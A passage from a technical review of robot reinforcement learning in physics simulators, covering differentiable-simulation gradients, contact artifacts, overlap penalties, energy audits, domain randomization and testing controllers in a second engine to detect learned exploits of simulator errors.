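An engine can avoid forces at a distance in the simulated motion by using a softer contact model only for the gradient. Paulus and colleagues do this by computing the motion twice, with the ordinary forces F and with the softened forces F̃, and combining them as

F_used = fixed(F) + F̃ − fixed(F̃)

"Fixed" marks a value that the program treats as a constant when it differentiates. The two F̃ terms cancel in the simulation, so the robot moves under F alone. In the gradient, only the derivative of F̃ remains. With this method, the gradient gives a useful direction for the missed billiard shot, although the white ball still passes the black one without moving it.

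Dojo, a research simulator for robots, obtains its soft gradients from the contact solver. The exact law says that the gap d times the normal force f is zero. In simplified form, Dojo's solver starts from a relaxed law

d · f = ρ

and reduces ρ until contact is nearly hard. With ρ = 0.01 J, the floor pushes with 10 N across a gap of 1 mm. With ρ = 10⁻⁶ J, the force is only 0.001 N. Dojo can use a small ρ for the motion and a larger one for the derivative.

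Shu and colleagues also describe work by Song and colleagues, who computed the motion of a four-legged robot with an ordinary simulator but took the gradient from a much simpler model that treated the robot as a single rigid body. The resulting controller worked on a real robot.

The engines discussed here differ in both the contact they simulate and the derivative they return:

| Engine | Simulated contact | Source of the derivative |
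|---|---|---|
| DiffTaichi's rigid-body simulator | Impulses, with the time of impact | The program as it ran |
| Brax, original version | Impulses with error correction | The program as it ran |
| Nimble | Hard | The exact contact equations, with optional substitutes where the derivative is zero |
| Dojo | Nearly hard | A softer version of the equations |
| DiffMJX with forces at a distance | MuJoCo's soft contact | A model in which nearby bodies also push each other |

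When a simulator softens contact only in the derivative, a controller cannot earn reward from a force at a distance, because that force never moves the robot. It can still exploit any other artifact in the simulated motion. The soft gradient no longer matches the simulated return, and Shu and colleagues warn that it may not be the gradient of any return. Training may therefore stall or settle on a poor motion, which would be a failure to learn rather than an exploit.

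### Short training windows

*Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, a 2022 paper, dealt with the growth of derivatives over time by cutting each simulation into short windows. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) calls its method Short-Horizon Actor-Critic, or SHAC. It differentiates through each window and uses a second learned function, the critic, to estimate the return after the window ends. For a window of N steps, the controller maximizes

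r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γᴺV(sₙ)

where r is the reward at each step, V is the critic's estimate and γ, here a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With a window of 32 steps, growth of 5 percent per step enlarges a change about 5 times instead of 17,000.

A single stiff contact can still spoil the gradient computed over a short window. A later method, AHAC, shortens the window when stiff contact occurs. Aditya and colleagues object that this discards information about how a command before the contact affects the motion after it, and a controller needs that information to learn to land or push off.

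Their own method keeps the contact in the window. When a foot presses down with more than 400 N, which exceeds the robot's weight, the simulator makes ten copies of the robot. It shifts the foot's position and velocity in each copy, with standard deviations of 1 cm and 2 cm/s. The copies run in parallel for two commands, and the simulator averages their states after each command. This also averages their derivatives, so a single extreme derivative has less effect.

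In the tests with the G1, this method reached rewards similar to PPO's with less than a tenth as many samples, while ordinary SHAC stalled at a low reward. After transfer to MuJoCo, the average error in the positions of the robot's parts was as follows:

| Motion | SHAC with averaged contacts | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 34.1 cm | 42.8 cm |
| Jump | 18.6 cm | 18.0 cm |
| Fight | 13.5 cm | 34.3 cm |
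| Dance | 18.5 cm | 19.0 cm |

PPO's small advantage in jumping is misleading because its robot kept both feet on the ground. The controllers trained with averaged contacts also performed the motions on a real G1 robot without further training.

The averaging alters the simulated motion, because the run continues from the average state. If one copy's foot rebounds at 1 m/s and another's is still falling at 1 m/s, their average is a foot at rest, which neither copy simulated. A controller could in principle learn to rely on the altered motion, but the successful transfer suggests these controllers didn't rely on it much.

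Averaging derivatives over random variations can also miss jumps, as in the throwing example. *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing* (Le Lidec, Montaut and colleagues, 2022) brought such averaging to differentiable simulators. Aditya and colleagues cite *Unbiased First-Order Randomized Smoothing for Differentiable Simulators* (Scheffler and colleagues, 2026) as work on the bias this averaging introduces. Aditya and colleagues' method avoids outright jumps by keeping κ finite.

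### Whether gradients lead to more exploitation

The most direct evidence comes from *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which compares SHAC and PPO on Ant. After training three controllers per method, the experiment varied contact stiffness and damping and averaged the reward over 100 runs. PPO's controllers performed more consistently. The paper's explanation is that accurate gradients can lead to a narrow peak in the return, where a small change in the physics sharply reduces the return, while sampling noise favors broader peaks. *Improving Generalization of Differentiable Simulator Policies with Sharpness-Aware Optimization*, which appears to come from the same project, reports that gradient-based methods earn more reward in training but cope less well with changes in the environment.

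This sensitivity doesn't prove exploitation, because the experiment changed the modeled material, not the numerical accuracy. The G1 results are also evidence against exploitation, since the gradient-trained controllers transferred better than the PPO-trained ones on three of the four motions. Contact stiffness during training may matter more than the choice between gradients and sampling. No published study appears to have trained controllers both ways and counted how many lost their advantage under more accurate numerics.

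Gradient-based and sampling-based methods should find different artifacts. When an artifact varies smoothly with the commands, a gradient points toward it from the first update. For example, a springy contact with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m that carries 100 N stores another 2 mJ for each extra newton. The derivative includes that gain before the robot has pressed harder, whereas sampling has to try the harder push first. Sampling can, however, find abrupt artifacts that the gradient misses. The false contact that launched a can from its basket appears suddenly at certain positions, so it doesn't affect the derivative just outside them, but a method that tries random movements can come across it by chance.

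## Stricter solver settings and penalties for physical violations

Whatever the training method, a designer can reduce an artifact by changing the engine's settings, or change the training signal so that it no longer rewards exploiting the artifact. Both approaches can create new problems.

### What each setting fixes and what it can worsen

| Change | Error it reduces | Cost | What it can worsen |
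|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step | Integration errors, late contacts, joint drift | More steps per simulated second | Ejection speed, if the engine removes an existing overlap in one step |
| More solver iterations | Wrong forces from an unfinished solve | Longer steps | Ejections caused by false contacts |
| Stiffer contacts | Sinking and creep | Often a smaller time step as well | Stability |
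| Lower limit on separation speed | Launches from overlaps | Overlaps that last longer | Success on some ordinary tasks |
| Finer collision shapes | Invisible surfaces and missing contact points | More contacts to find and solve | Overflow of a fixed contact limit |

The required time step depends on the task. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. They ran 120 physics steps per second, the highest rate they found practical. At that rate, a peg moving at 5 cm/s travels 0.4 mm per step, which is most of the clearance.

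More solver iterations help only if the solver is converging to the correct solution. When PhysX reported a false overlap, extra iterations made the ejection faster. Limiting the separation speed slows the ejection but keeps the bodies overlapped for longer. In the can tests of *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, PhysX removed an overlap in about 2.6 ms at the benchmark's settings. With a limit of 0.1 m/s, it took about 170 ms, so the can was partly inside the wall for more than 40 time steps. Applying a 1 m/s limit throughout whole episodes also made some tasks harder.

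Finer shapes can overload a GPU engine. *ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) built the surfaces of a block and a box with a hole from 512 small spheres in MuJoCo. Training was stable with 256 parallel worlds, but with 512 or more, the number of contacts exceeded the engine's fixed limit, the engine dropped some, and training diverged in all three runs. Simpler shapes can also be more stable, as JJJK found with the humanoid that kept flying off.

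Designers often add friction or damping to stabilize a simulation, but this can make a controller less accurate on a real robot. Tang and colleagues' controllers at first stopped short of their targets on the real arm. Removing every friction and damping value that had no physical basis partly solved the problem.

### A gripper that crashed when it squeezed

Stiffening a contact has two opposite effects on how fast an overlapped body leaves. In MuJoCo, with the default damping ratio and no load, a body released at depth d reaches at most

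v = d / (2.718 T)

where T is the contact's time constant. For a 1 cm overlap, reducing T from 20 ms to 4 ms raises this speed from 0.18 to 0.92 m/s, which is 25 times the energy. But if a steady load produced the overlap, its depth is proportional to T², so the exit speed falls in proportion to T. Stiffer contacts therefore help against steady pressing and hurt when the depth has another cause, such as a bad starting pose or a false contact.

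These formulas assume the time step is short enough to resolve the contact. A critically damped contact becomes unstable when T is less than about 1.2 time steps, by the stability limit given earlier.

In *Debugging a new RL manipulation environment*, Frizza (2026) trained a simulated arm to lift a cube in MuJoCo and made the gripper's contacts very stiff because the gripper had been sinking too far into objects. With these contacts, some training runs crashed when invalid numbers appeared in the simulation state. A tool that saves the 100 time steps before such a crash showed the robot intersecting itself.

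Frizza began ending episodes at any self-intersection, which made crashes less common. Later recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed. By the formula above, stiffer contacts should have made a steady squeeze safer, so either the time step was probably too long for the stiffer contacts, or the overlap had formed too suddenly. The account doesn't include the time step or the stiffer contact settings, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

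Replacing the gripper's detailed mesh with a plain box greatly reduced the penetration. Frizza also switched to the elliptic friction cone and raised impratio to 30, which slowed the cube's slipping. With these changes, the default contact softness worked and crashes became rare. The problem had come largely from the gripper's shape and friction settings, so stiffening the contacts was the wrong fix.

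### IndustReal's penalty for overlap

Tang and colleagues also changed how the controller learned from episodes with overlaps. They trained in Isaac Gym, where a peg could sink into the side of its hole, and worried that a controller would learn to exploit this. Their method, called a simulation-aware policy update, works as follows:

1. Sample 1,000 points on and inside the peg's mesh.
2. Use the current poses to place those points relative to the hole.
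3. For each point inside the solid part around the hole, find the distance to the nearest surface.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the overlap depth d.
5. If d exceeds 1 mm, leave the episode's return out of the controller's update. Otherwise, multiply the return by 1 − tanh(d/ε).

The constant ε sets how quickly the weight falls. If ε were 1 mm, an overlap of 0.1 mm would keep 90 percent of the return, 0.5 mm would keep 54 percent and 0.9 mm would keep 28 percent.

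This multiplication discourages overlap only if returns are positive. A weight of 0.1 would turn a return of −50 into −5, so deeper overlap would increase the return. IndustReal's main reward is the negative logarithm of the peg's average distance from its goal in meters, so the reward is positive when that distance is below one meter.

The paper describes one check per episode. If a program checks only the final pose, it misses any overlap that ended earlier. The check can also miss overlap between points. On a peg 8 mm wide and 50 mm long, 1,000 points spread over the surface would be about 1.2 mm apart, so a sharp edge could press in between them.

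Tang and colleagues trained controllers with four versions of the update and tested each in simulation with 1,000 attempts for each of five random seeds. They first counted successes with any depth of overlap, then only those in which the overlap stayed below limits from 2 mm down to 0.5 mm.

| Version | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| No use of overlap | Below 40% at the strictest and loosest limits |
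| Discard deep episodes only | Below 40% at the strictest and loosest limits |
| Weight returns only | Below 40% at the strictest and loosest limits |
| Discard and weight | 84.9–87.6% across all limits |

The combined version did far better, but this doesn't show that it stopped a successful exploit. A controller that relied on overlap should have scored well when successes counted at any depth of overlap, and the one trained without the check did not. The update seems to have made the task easier to learn. The paper doesn't explain why neither half worked alone. One possibility is that discarding an episode removes the reward for a deep overlap without penalizing it, while weighting still lets the controller learn from episodes with badly wrong contacts.

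The controllers transferred well to a real Franka arm. With parts placed in the gripper by hand, the arm fully inserted 46 of 60 pegs, 37 of 40 gears and 17 of 20 electrical plugs, or 100 of 120 parts in total. When it also had to find and pick up the parts, it inserted 107 of 120. Most failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole.

These tests used the whole system, which included a new reward, a gradual increase in difficulty and a correction for positioning errors on the real arm. Tang and colleagues didn't test the four versions of the update on the robot, so the update's contribution to the transfer is unknown.

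### Work since IndustReal

Few later projects appear to measure overlap during training. Abuelsamen notes in a survey that NVIDIA's benchmark code still reduces the reward in assembly tasks as the overlap depth approaches a millimeter. But none of the survey's 21 methods for turning an object in a robot hand penalizes overlap in the controller's reward.

In ConCent, Kim and colleagues replayed a human demonstration in simulation and found that only 78 of their 512 spheres touched anything. They kept those 78 as solid objects and made the rest exert no force. The controller still loses reward when one of the non-solid spheres overlaps another object, and a severe overlap ends the episode.

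On a real robot, this controller inserted a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole in 16 of 20 attempts. A controller trained with a hand-designed reward and unadjusted contact shapes succeeded in 6 of 20. Without adjusting the shapes to match the demonstration, the full method succeeded in only 4 of 20, so the adjustment was an important part of the difference. No experiment removed only the overlap penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

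Other projects act on causes or symptoms of overlap:

- *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) avoids overlaps at the start of an episode. It varies the starting pose by briefly pushing the objects, because moving them directly to random positions can place them inside the hand.
- *DeVI* (2026) attributes some of the overlap between simulated hands and objects to the fixed number of solver iterations. Following *MaskedManipulator* (2025), it penalizes the power used by the hand's joints instead of the overlap depth.
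- *HydroShear* (2026) first trains a controller with no penalty on contact, then continues training with a penalty on contact force. This lets the controller learn the task before it learns to be gentle, but the first stage can also teach it to use an artifact.

*InsertAnything* (2026) reports the strongest transfer of these projects. A controller trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg succeeded in 95 percent of attempts across eight new insertion tasks on a real robot. The paper emphasizes a reward that coordinates alignment with insertion, a smoothed force signal, and a change to how training adds random variation to the commands.

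### Ending episodes and limiting torque

Ending an episode at a violation removes the reward the controller would have earned afterward, which deters violations only if that reward would have been positive. If the controller would lose 0.1 points on each of the next 200 steps, ending the episode avoids a loss of 20 points, and it may learn to make the body intersect itself. The designer can prevent this by adding a penalty for the violation that is larger than any loss avoided by ending the episode.

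The controller also keeps any reward it received before the cutoff. If a launch adds 2 m of distance before a check detects it, the controller may still benefit. The program should therefore withhold the reward for the step in which the violation began and for every step after it.

Joint-limit checks need some tolerance because soft limits allow small overruns. A designer could measure the overrun in slow, ordinary movements and end an episode only when an overrun is several times larger than that. The designer could instead apply a large penalty, like the one Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used.

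A torque limit reduces how hard a robot can press into a soft contact, and a limit on how fast the torque can change restricts rapid shaking. Suppose a motor can supply 20 N·m in either direction and its torque can change by 200 N·m per second. A full reversal then takes 0.2 s, and at ten cycles per second the torque can swing only between −5 and 5 N·m. But the same rate limit means that a leg catching a fall can add only 4 N·m in the first 20 ms, which may be too slow.

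Many designers penalize changes in the command instead of setting a firm limit, as *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) does for a robot hand. A controller can still shake if shaking gains more reward than the penalty takes away. Squared penalties are especially weak against small, frequent changes. One change of size 1 incurs the same penalty as 100 changes of size 0.1, although the small ones add up to ten times as much movement.

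Frizza ran into this problem after fixing the contacts. The arm still vibrated, and a squared penalty on all joint motion only partly helped. The controller learned to lift the cube after Frizza lowered the motor gains, which made the motors respond less sharply to each command.

### An energy audit

A check for excess energy has to allow for the work of the motors, since a real robot also gains energy when it jumps. Over any period, the change in a simulated robot's mechanical energy should satisfy

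ΔE = W_motors − L_joints + W_contacts

where W_motors is the work done by the motors, L_joints is the energy lost to joint damping, and W_contacts is the work done by contacts. On a fixed floor, W_contacts should be zero or negative over a full hop, as in the earlier test of the floor's work.

Suppose a 2 kg robot hops in place and reaches a height of 30 cm on one hop and 35 cm on the next. Comparing the two highest points, with the legs in the same position and nothing moving, gives:

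| Quantity | Energy |
|---|---|
| Gain in mechanical energy (2 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.05 m) | 0.98 J |
| Motor work while extending the leg | 3.00 J |
| Motor work while braking | −2.40 J |
| Loss in the joints | 0.20 J |
| Work done by the floor (0.98 − 0.60 + 0.20) | 0.58 J |

The floor added 0.58 J, which a real fixed floor cannot do. The cause could be error correction at the contact or integration error, since the 0.58 J remainder would include either. Repeating the hop with a shorter time step would help tell them apart.

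The motor work must keep its sign. *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2026) penalizes the absolute value of each joint's work during training, which suits its goal of reducing effort. In the hopping example, however, absolute work would come to 5.40 J, and the floor would appear to have absorbed energy.

The audit also has to calculate work using the right speed within each step. Suppose a constant torque of 10 N·m acts for 5 ms on a joint with an inertia of 0.05 kg·m² that starts from rest. The joint reaches 1 rad/s and gains 25 mJ. Using the speed at the start of the step gives zero work, so the audit would show a false gain of 25 mJ. At 200 steps per second, such errors could amount to 5 W. Using the average of the speeds at the start and end of the step gives the correct 25 mJ. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael average the power at the start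 and end of each step when they use a similar energy balance to look for simulator faults, but their method doesn't cover walking with frequent contact.

An energy total for the whole scene can hide an artifact. The can that left its basket gained 2.4 J, but if friction elsewhere had removed 3 J in the same period, the contacts together would have shown a net loss. Auditing each object or contact separately is safer.

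### Whether a penalty moves the problem elsewhere

A controller penalized for one violation may find another that nobody measures. For example, a box-shaped friction limit allows extra grip along its diagonals. An energy audit cannot detect this because a foot that doesn't slip does no work on the ground, however strong its grip.

A measurement can also miss the violation it was designed to detect. Abuelsamen describes D-Grasp, a grasping method for which no overlap between hand and object is measured inside its simulator, where the meshes are simplified for speed. To get a meaningful depth, D-Grasp's developers remeasured one frame with the original hand and a detailed object mesh. A penalty based on the simplified shapes would not have discouraged that overlap.

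No published study appears to have penalized one physical violation and then measured whether others increased. Frizza's experience suggests this might happen, since the crashes caused by squeezing came to light after self-intersection ended episodes. But the squeezing may have been happening all along, and neither behavior seems to have earned extra reward. The hide-and-seek experiment is a clearer case of agents finding a new exploit after another was blocked, because they found physics errors after the team stopped them from running away forever, though running away was not a physics violation.

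Improving one measure of a robot's motion can make another worse. Fu and colleagues compared their smoother humanoid with their main baseline in eight pairs of episodes. The smoother humanoid's motors used 43 percent less power on average, but their total torque was 6 percent higher. Neither change was a physics violation, but a researcher who recorded only power would have missed the increase in torque.

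Sometimes a penalty stops useful behavior instead. Abuelsamen describes controllers that learned not to touch an object because contact moved it off the path they were rewarded for following. In RotateIt, the hand learned only to hold the object still when unwanted rotation was penalized, so its developers introduced the penalty gradually.

A direct test would train controllers with and without a penalty on overlap depth and record contact work, joint overruns and grip in both groups. If the penalized controllers had shallower overlaps but gained more energy from contacts than the others, the penalty would have changed the exploit without removing it.

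## Randomized physics and tests in a second engine

A penalty works only against violations that the designer has thought to measure. The designer can also guard against exploits without knowing them in advance, either by varying the physics during training so that an exploit rarely works, or by testing the finished controller in a different engine.

### How varied physics can remove an exploit

Physics randomization, also called domain or dynamics randomization, draws new values of mass, friction and other parameters at the start of each episode. Training then raises the average return over the draws. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) adopted the method partly because earlier controllers had exploited quirks of their simulators to move in ways that real robots cannot.

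Suppose a foot-tapping trick adds 50 points to the return in one-fifth of the sampled contact settings and costs 30 points in the rest, where the robot stumbles. On average it is worth

0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 30 = −14

Training therefore drops the trick, although training under a single favorable setting would have kept it. The outcome depends on how many points the trick loses where it fails. If it loses only 5, its average value is +6 and training keeps it.

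A controller with memory can also learn to use a trick mainly in the settings where it helps. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a robot hand to turn a block, with a neural network that remembers earlier steps. After five seconds in simulation, the network's memory predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 percent of cases. If a controller recognized favorable contact settings equally well, it would use the foot-tapping trick in 80 percent of the good draws and 20 percent of the bad ones. The trick would then add 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 points to the average return, so training would keep it. Memory helps a controller adapt to a real robot, but because it also allows this selective use of tricks, designers should check the return in each setting as well as the average.

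### Errors present in every draw

Randomizing mass and friction does not discourage a controller from exploiting an error that doesn't depend on them, because the exploit gains the same reward in every draw. PhysX's faulty collision threshold is one such error. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, making the can ten times heavier barely changed how often the engine threw it. The box-shaped friction limit is another. Varying the friction coefficient scales the grip equally in all directions, so the grip along the diagonal stays 41 percent too strong.

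In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) encountered a shared error when they trained controllers for the four-legged robot Minitaur in PyBullet. Bullet's built-in position motor computes its force from the joint's state at the end of the step, so it can stay stable at high gains that make a real motor oscillate. The simulation also had no delay between sensing and acting. Controllers trained this way did well in simulation but poorly on the robot, even when training included random pushes. After the team added realistic delays and a motor model based on measurements, controllers trained with the same pushes performed about equally well in simulation and on the robot.

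Varying a numerical setting can sometimes help where varying a material property does not. The light lower leg described earlier, with its stiff knee servo, becomes unstable at time steps above about 4.5 ms. With a fixed 5 ms step, a controller can exploit the resulting oscillation in every episode. If the program instead draws each episode's step uniformly from 2 to 5 ms, the exploit works in only about 18 percent of episodes. As in the earlier test with a shorter step, the duration of each motor command and the contact stiffness must stay the same.

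### What designers vary, and how far

| Quantity | Tan and colleagues, Minitaur | Peng and colleagues, arm pushing a puck | Andrychowicz and colleagues, robot hand | Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of links | 80–120% | 25–400% | 50–150% | 80–130% |
| Friction | 0.5–1.25 | 0.1–5 | 70–130% of default | 0.4–1.1 |
| Motor strength or gain | 80–120% | 50–200% | 75–150% | Learned motor model instead |
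| Delay | 0–40 ms | 1–8 ms added on average | Random delays | Not listed |

None of the four lists of ranges includes contact stiffness or the engine's time step, although changing these is more likely to disrupt a numerical exploit than changing the mass. Tan and colleagues left every contact parameter except friction at Bullet's default because the others are hard to measure. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also varied the restitution of the feet.

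Designers choose ranges in several ways. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur apart and weighed its pieces, so they could keep the range for mass narrow. They had only estimated the inertia, so they varied it from 50 to 150 percent of the estimate. Peng and colleagues did little calibration and used very wide ranges. Wide ranges can fail on harder tasks. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) describes a robot arm that could not learn to open a drawer when the cabinet's position varied too widely. Its method starts with a narrow range and adjusts it after trials in the target scene, until the controller behaves similarly there and in simulation.

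Ranges can also change without data from the target robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, introduced automatic domain randomization, which makes the simulated environments more varied and difficult as training continues. *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2020) explains that this method centers each range on a calibrated value, as ordinary randomization does, but adjusts the range's width. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) searches for a wide distribution in which the controller still succeeds.

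Tying the range to the controller's success can preserve an exploit. If the exploit works only up to a certain contact stiffness, the controller starts to fail beyond that point, and the program may stop widening the range there, so that the exploit works in every draw. Designers can avoid this by setting a minimum range from measurements.

### What the early experiments measured

Peng and colleagues trained a Fetch arm in MuJoCo to push a puck to a target, varying 95 parameters. On the real arm, their best controller succeeded in 89 percent of trials, while one trained without randomization failed all ten. The second controller also lacked memory, so a fairer comparison is with a memoryless controller trained with randomization, which succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials. They then retrained the best controller with one quantity at a time left unvaried:

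| Left out of the randomization | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Link masses | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction | 48% | 27 |
| Time between commands | 29% | 17 |
| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Delay and sensor noise mattered most, and neither is a contact error.

Andrychowicz and colleagues counted how many times in a row a real robot hand could turn a block to a requested position. The median over ten trials was 13 when training included all randomizations, 2 without the physics randomizations, and 0 without any randomizations. It was also 2 when training left out added effects that the simulator doesn't model, such as play in the motors and random forces on the block. Trials with everything included ranged from 1 to 50, but the best trial without physics randomizations reached only 7.

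These results are strong evidence that randomization helps controllers work on real robots, but weak evidence that it removes exploits. A controller trained without delays may fail on a real robot because of a delay, even if no simulator artifact contributed to its return. None of these experiments tested whether randomization removes a known exploit. Researchers could test this by rewarding a controller for the can's height, as proposed earlier, with and without randomized masses and contact settings.

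Xie, Da and colleagues showed in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) that controllers don't always need randomization to transfer well. They trained controllers for the four-legged robot Laikago in Isaac Gym with fixed physics, and the real robot trotted and paced without further training. When they made the motor servos four times stiffer, the controllers failed on the robot whether or not they had been trained with randomization. The controllers were rewarded for following a reference gait, so they had less to gain from exploiting the simulator than they would have had with a reward for speed.

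### When randomization impedes learning

Randomization slows training. The robot hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn its task in a fixed simulation and about 100 years to reach the same performance with everything randomized.

Randomization can also make a controller too cautious. In the Laikago experiments, it lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s. The robot trained without randomization also reached the higher speed on real ground, so the extra speed was not a simulator artifact, and randomization had removed useful performance. Xie and colleagues recommend varying only the parameters that matter. Controllers trained with fixed physics failed when the delay exceeded 17 ms, but a controller trained with only the delay randomized, up to 20 ms, could handle 32 ms.

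In the position paper *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein and colleagues argue that this caution has led teams to rely less on randomization and more on fitting one simulator closely to the robot. They object that the fitted values may not carry over to another engine, which ties a team to the first one, and that a realistic model can make it harder for a large robot to discover how to walk. If a humanoid doubles in every dimension, its mass grows 8-fold and the servo stiffness it needs grows 16-fold, but the available motor torque grows only about 8-fold. The same random joint command then requires twice as large a share of the available torque, so the motors hit their limits more often early in training. The argument is plausible, but they support it with one case, the humanoid Apollo, and don't report training the same robot the conventional way for comparison.

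In other tasks, narrower randomization hurts performance. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) left one group of parameters out of the randomization at a time and tested the resulting controllers in simulation. Success fell below 70 percent when either soil or obstacle properties were not varied, and to about 80 percent when camera settings were not varied. Excavators work in many kinds of soil, so these variations prepare the controller for real differences as well as for modeling errors.

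### Running the controller in a second engine

If a controller's return depends on an artifact that a second engine doesn't have, the return should drop in that engine. *Humanoid-Gym* (2024) describes its standard procedure as training humanoids in Isaac Gym and then analyzing them in MuJoCo.

Some controllers do well in this test. *GLoRI* (2026) moved a humanoid controller from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo without retraining. The humanoid followed recorded human motions, such as carrying a box, and completed 97 percent of those used in training and 94 percent of new ones.

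Other controllers do badly in a second engine. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy 14 recorded motions in each of three simulators, without randomizing the physics, and tested it in four. An attempt counted as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a meter.

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
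|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet controllers trained in Isaac Gym did worse in Isaac Sim than in MuJoCo. Performance can therefore drop sharply even when the physics engine stays the same. The drop may come from settings that the team could not match exactly, such as the rotor inertia that caused failures in *SKooP*. These controllers were also rewarded for copying a motion, so training was less likely to favor speed gained from simulator errors.

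A drop in performance can also come from a part of the controller unrelated to contact forces. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) moved controllers for human-to-robot handovers from Bullet to Isaac Gym. An older method's success rate fell below 20 percent. The new method kept a higher rate but also lost some performance, partly because it began closing the gripper at the wrong moment.

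Sometimes a controller does better in the second engine. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm in Isaac Gym and replayed the controller in MuJoCo. With the arm held low, the error in turning speed was 0.23 rad/s in Isaac Gym, where the body oscillated, and 0.12 rad/s in MuJoCo. But in MuJoCo the feet slid while the robot stood still. Raising impratio, a friction setting, from 1 to 100 nearly stopped the sliding and brought the error at rest close to zero. This improvement came from the setting, not the controller, and Liu and colleagues consider that much grip unrealistic.

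To interpret a drop in score in the second engine, researchers need an ordinary controller for comparison. Suppose a suspiciously fast controller scores 100 points in the first engine and 60 in the second, while a plain walking controller scores 70 and 45. They lose 40 and 36 percent, so the fast controller's drop is weak evidence of exploitation. It would be stronger evidence if the plain controller had kept 65 points. Researchers could also train the fast controller briefly in the second engine. If it soon regains its speed with the same gait, the gait didn't depend on an artifact found only in the first engine.

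### What passing does not show

A controller can pass the test and still exploit an error that both engines share.

| Engines | Shared approximation | Exploit that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim | PhysX's fast removal of overlaps | Launching objects or the robot itself |
| MuJoCo and Drake | Convex relaxation | Skidding to lift the feet |
| Bullet and ODE's faster solver | Separate friction limits on each axis | Pushing off along the diagonal |
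| MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp | Soft friction | Letting an object creep through a firm grip |

Mistakes in the robot model also carry over to the second engine. If the simulated motors have no speed limit, a simulated cheetah that cartwheels at 180 km/h in one engine might do so in any other.

Calibrating the second engine to the real robot makes the test more informative, but only for what the calibration covers. *Humanoid-Gym* compared the motion of a swinging leg in MuJoCo and on the real robot and found it nearly identical. This comparison tests the motors and joints, but not the contact between foot and floor.

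Errors in a widely used simulator could affect whole fields of research. Nearly all the robot-hand methods in Abuelsamen's survey that train by trial and error in simulation use the same simulator, so agreement between their results is weak evidence that the results don't depend on that simulator's physics.

### Training in several engines at once

Researchers can also use several engines during training. Tan and colleagues cite 2012 work on this idea by Boeing and Bräunl. In PolySim, one learning program collects experience from Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis in parallel and updates a single controller. An intermediate program matches friction, motor gains and other settings as closely as each engine allows.

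The controller trained in all three engines succeeded in about 56 percent of attempts in MuJoCo, an engine it had not trained in. That was only 6 percentage points better than training in Isaac Gym alone, and 53 points better than training in Isaac Sim alone, which is the comparison Lei and colleagues emphasize. Training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together gave 10 percent, so the choice of engines matters more than their number. Training in one engine after another worked poorly because the controller tended to forget what it had learned in earlier ones.

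One comparison suggests that training in several engines can help more than randomizing parameters. On one motion tested in MuJoCo, controllers trained with randomized parameters in Isaac Gym alone or Isaac Sim alone succeeded 10 percent of the time. Training in both also gave 10 percent, but adding Genesis raised the success rate to 100 percent. This fits the idea that adding a different physics engine helps more than adding a second simulator built on PhysX, though one motion is too little evidence to establish it. The team also ran controllers on a real G1 robot but reported no comparison with controllers trained in one engine.

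The slowest engine limits the speed of parallel training. Each update took 5.0 s with all three engines, compared with 4.7 s for Genesis alone and 2.1 s for Isaac Gym alone.

Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of engines can be closer to reality than any one of them, but the proof assumes that the engines' worst errors don't coincide. Suppose one engine misplaces a landing foot by 2 cm but simulates sliding correctly, while another misplaces a sliding foot by 2 cm but simulates landing correctly. An equal mixture is wrong by 1 cm on average in each case, so its worst error is half that of either engine. If both engines make the same error at landing, mixing them doesn't reduce it.

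The same reasoning applies to exploits. Suppose a trick gains 50 points in PhysX and loses 30 in other engines. If training is split equally among Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis, the trick works in the first two, which use PhysX, and gains about 23 points on average, so training keeps it. If a simulator that doesn't use PhysX replaced Isaac Sim, the trick would lose about 3 points on average and training would drop it.
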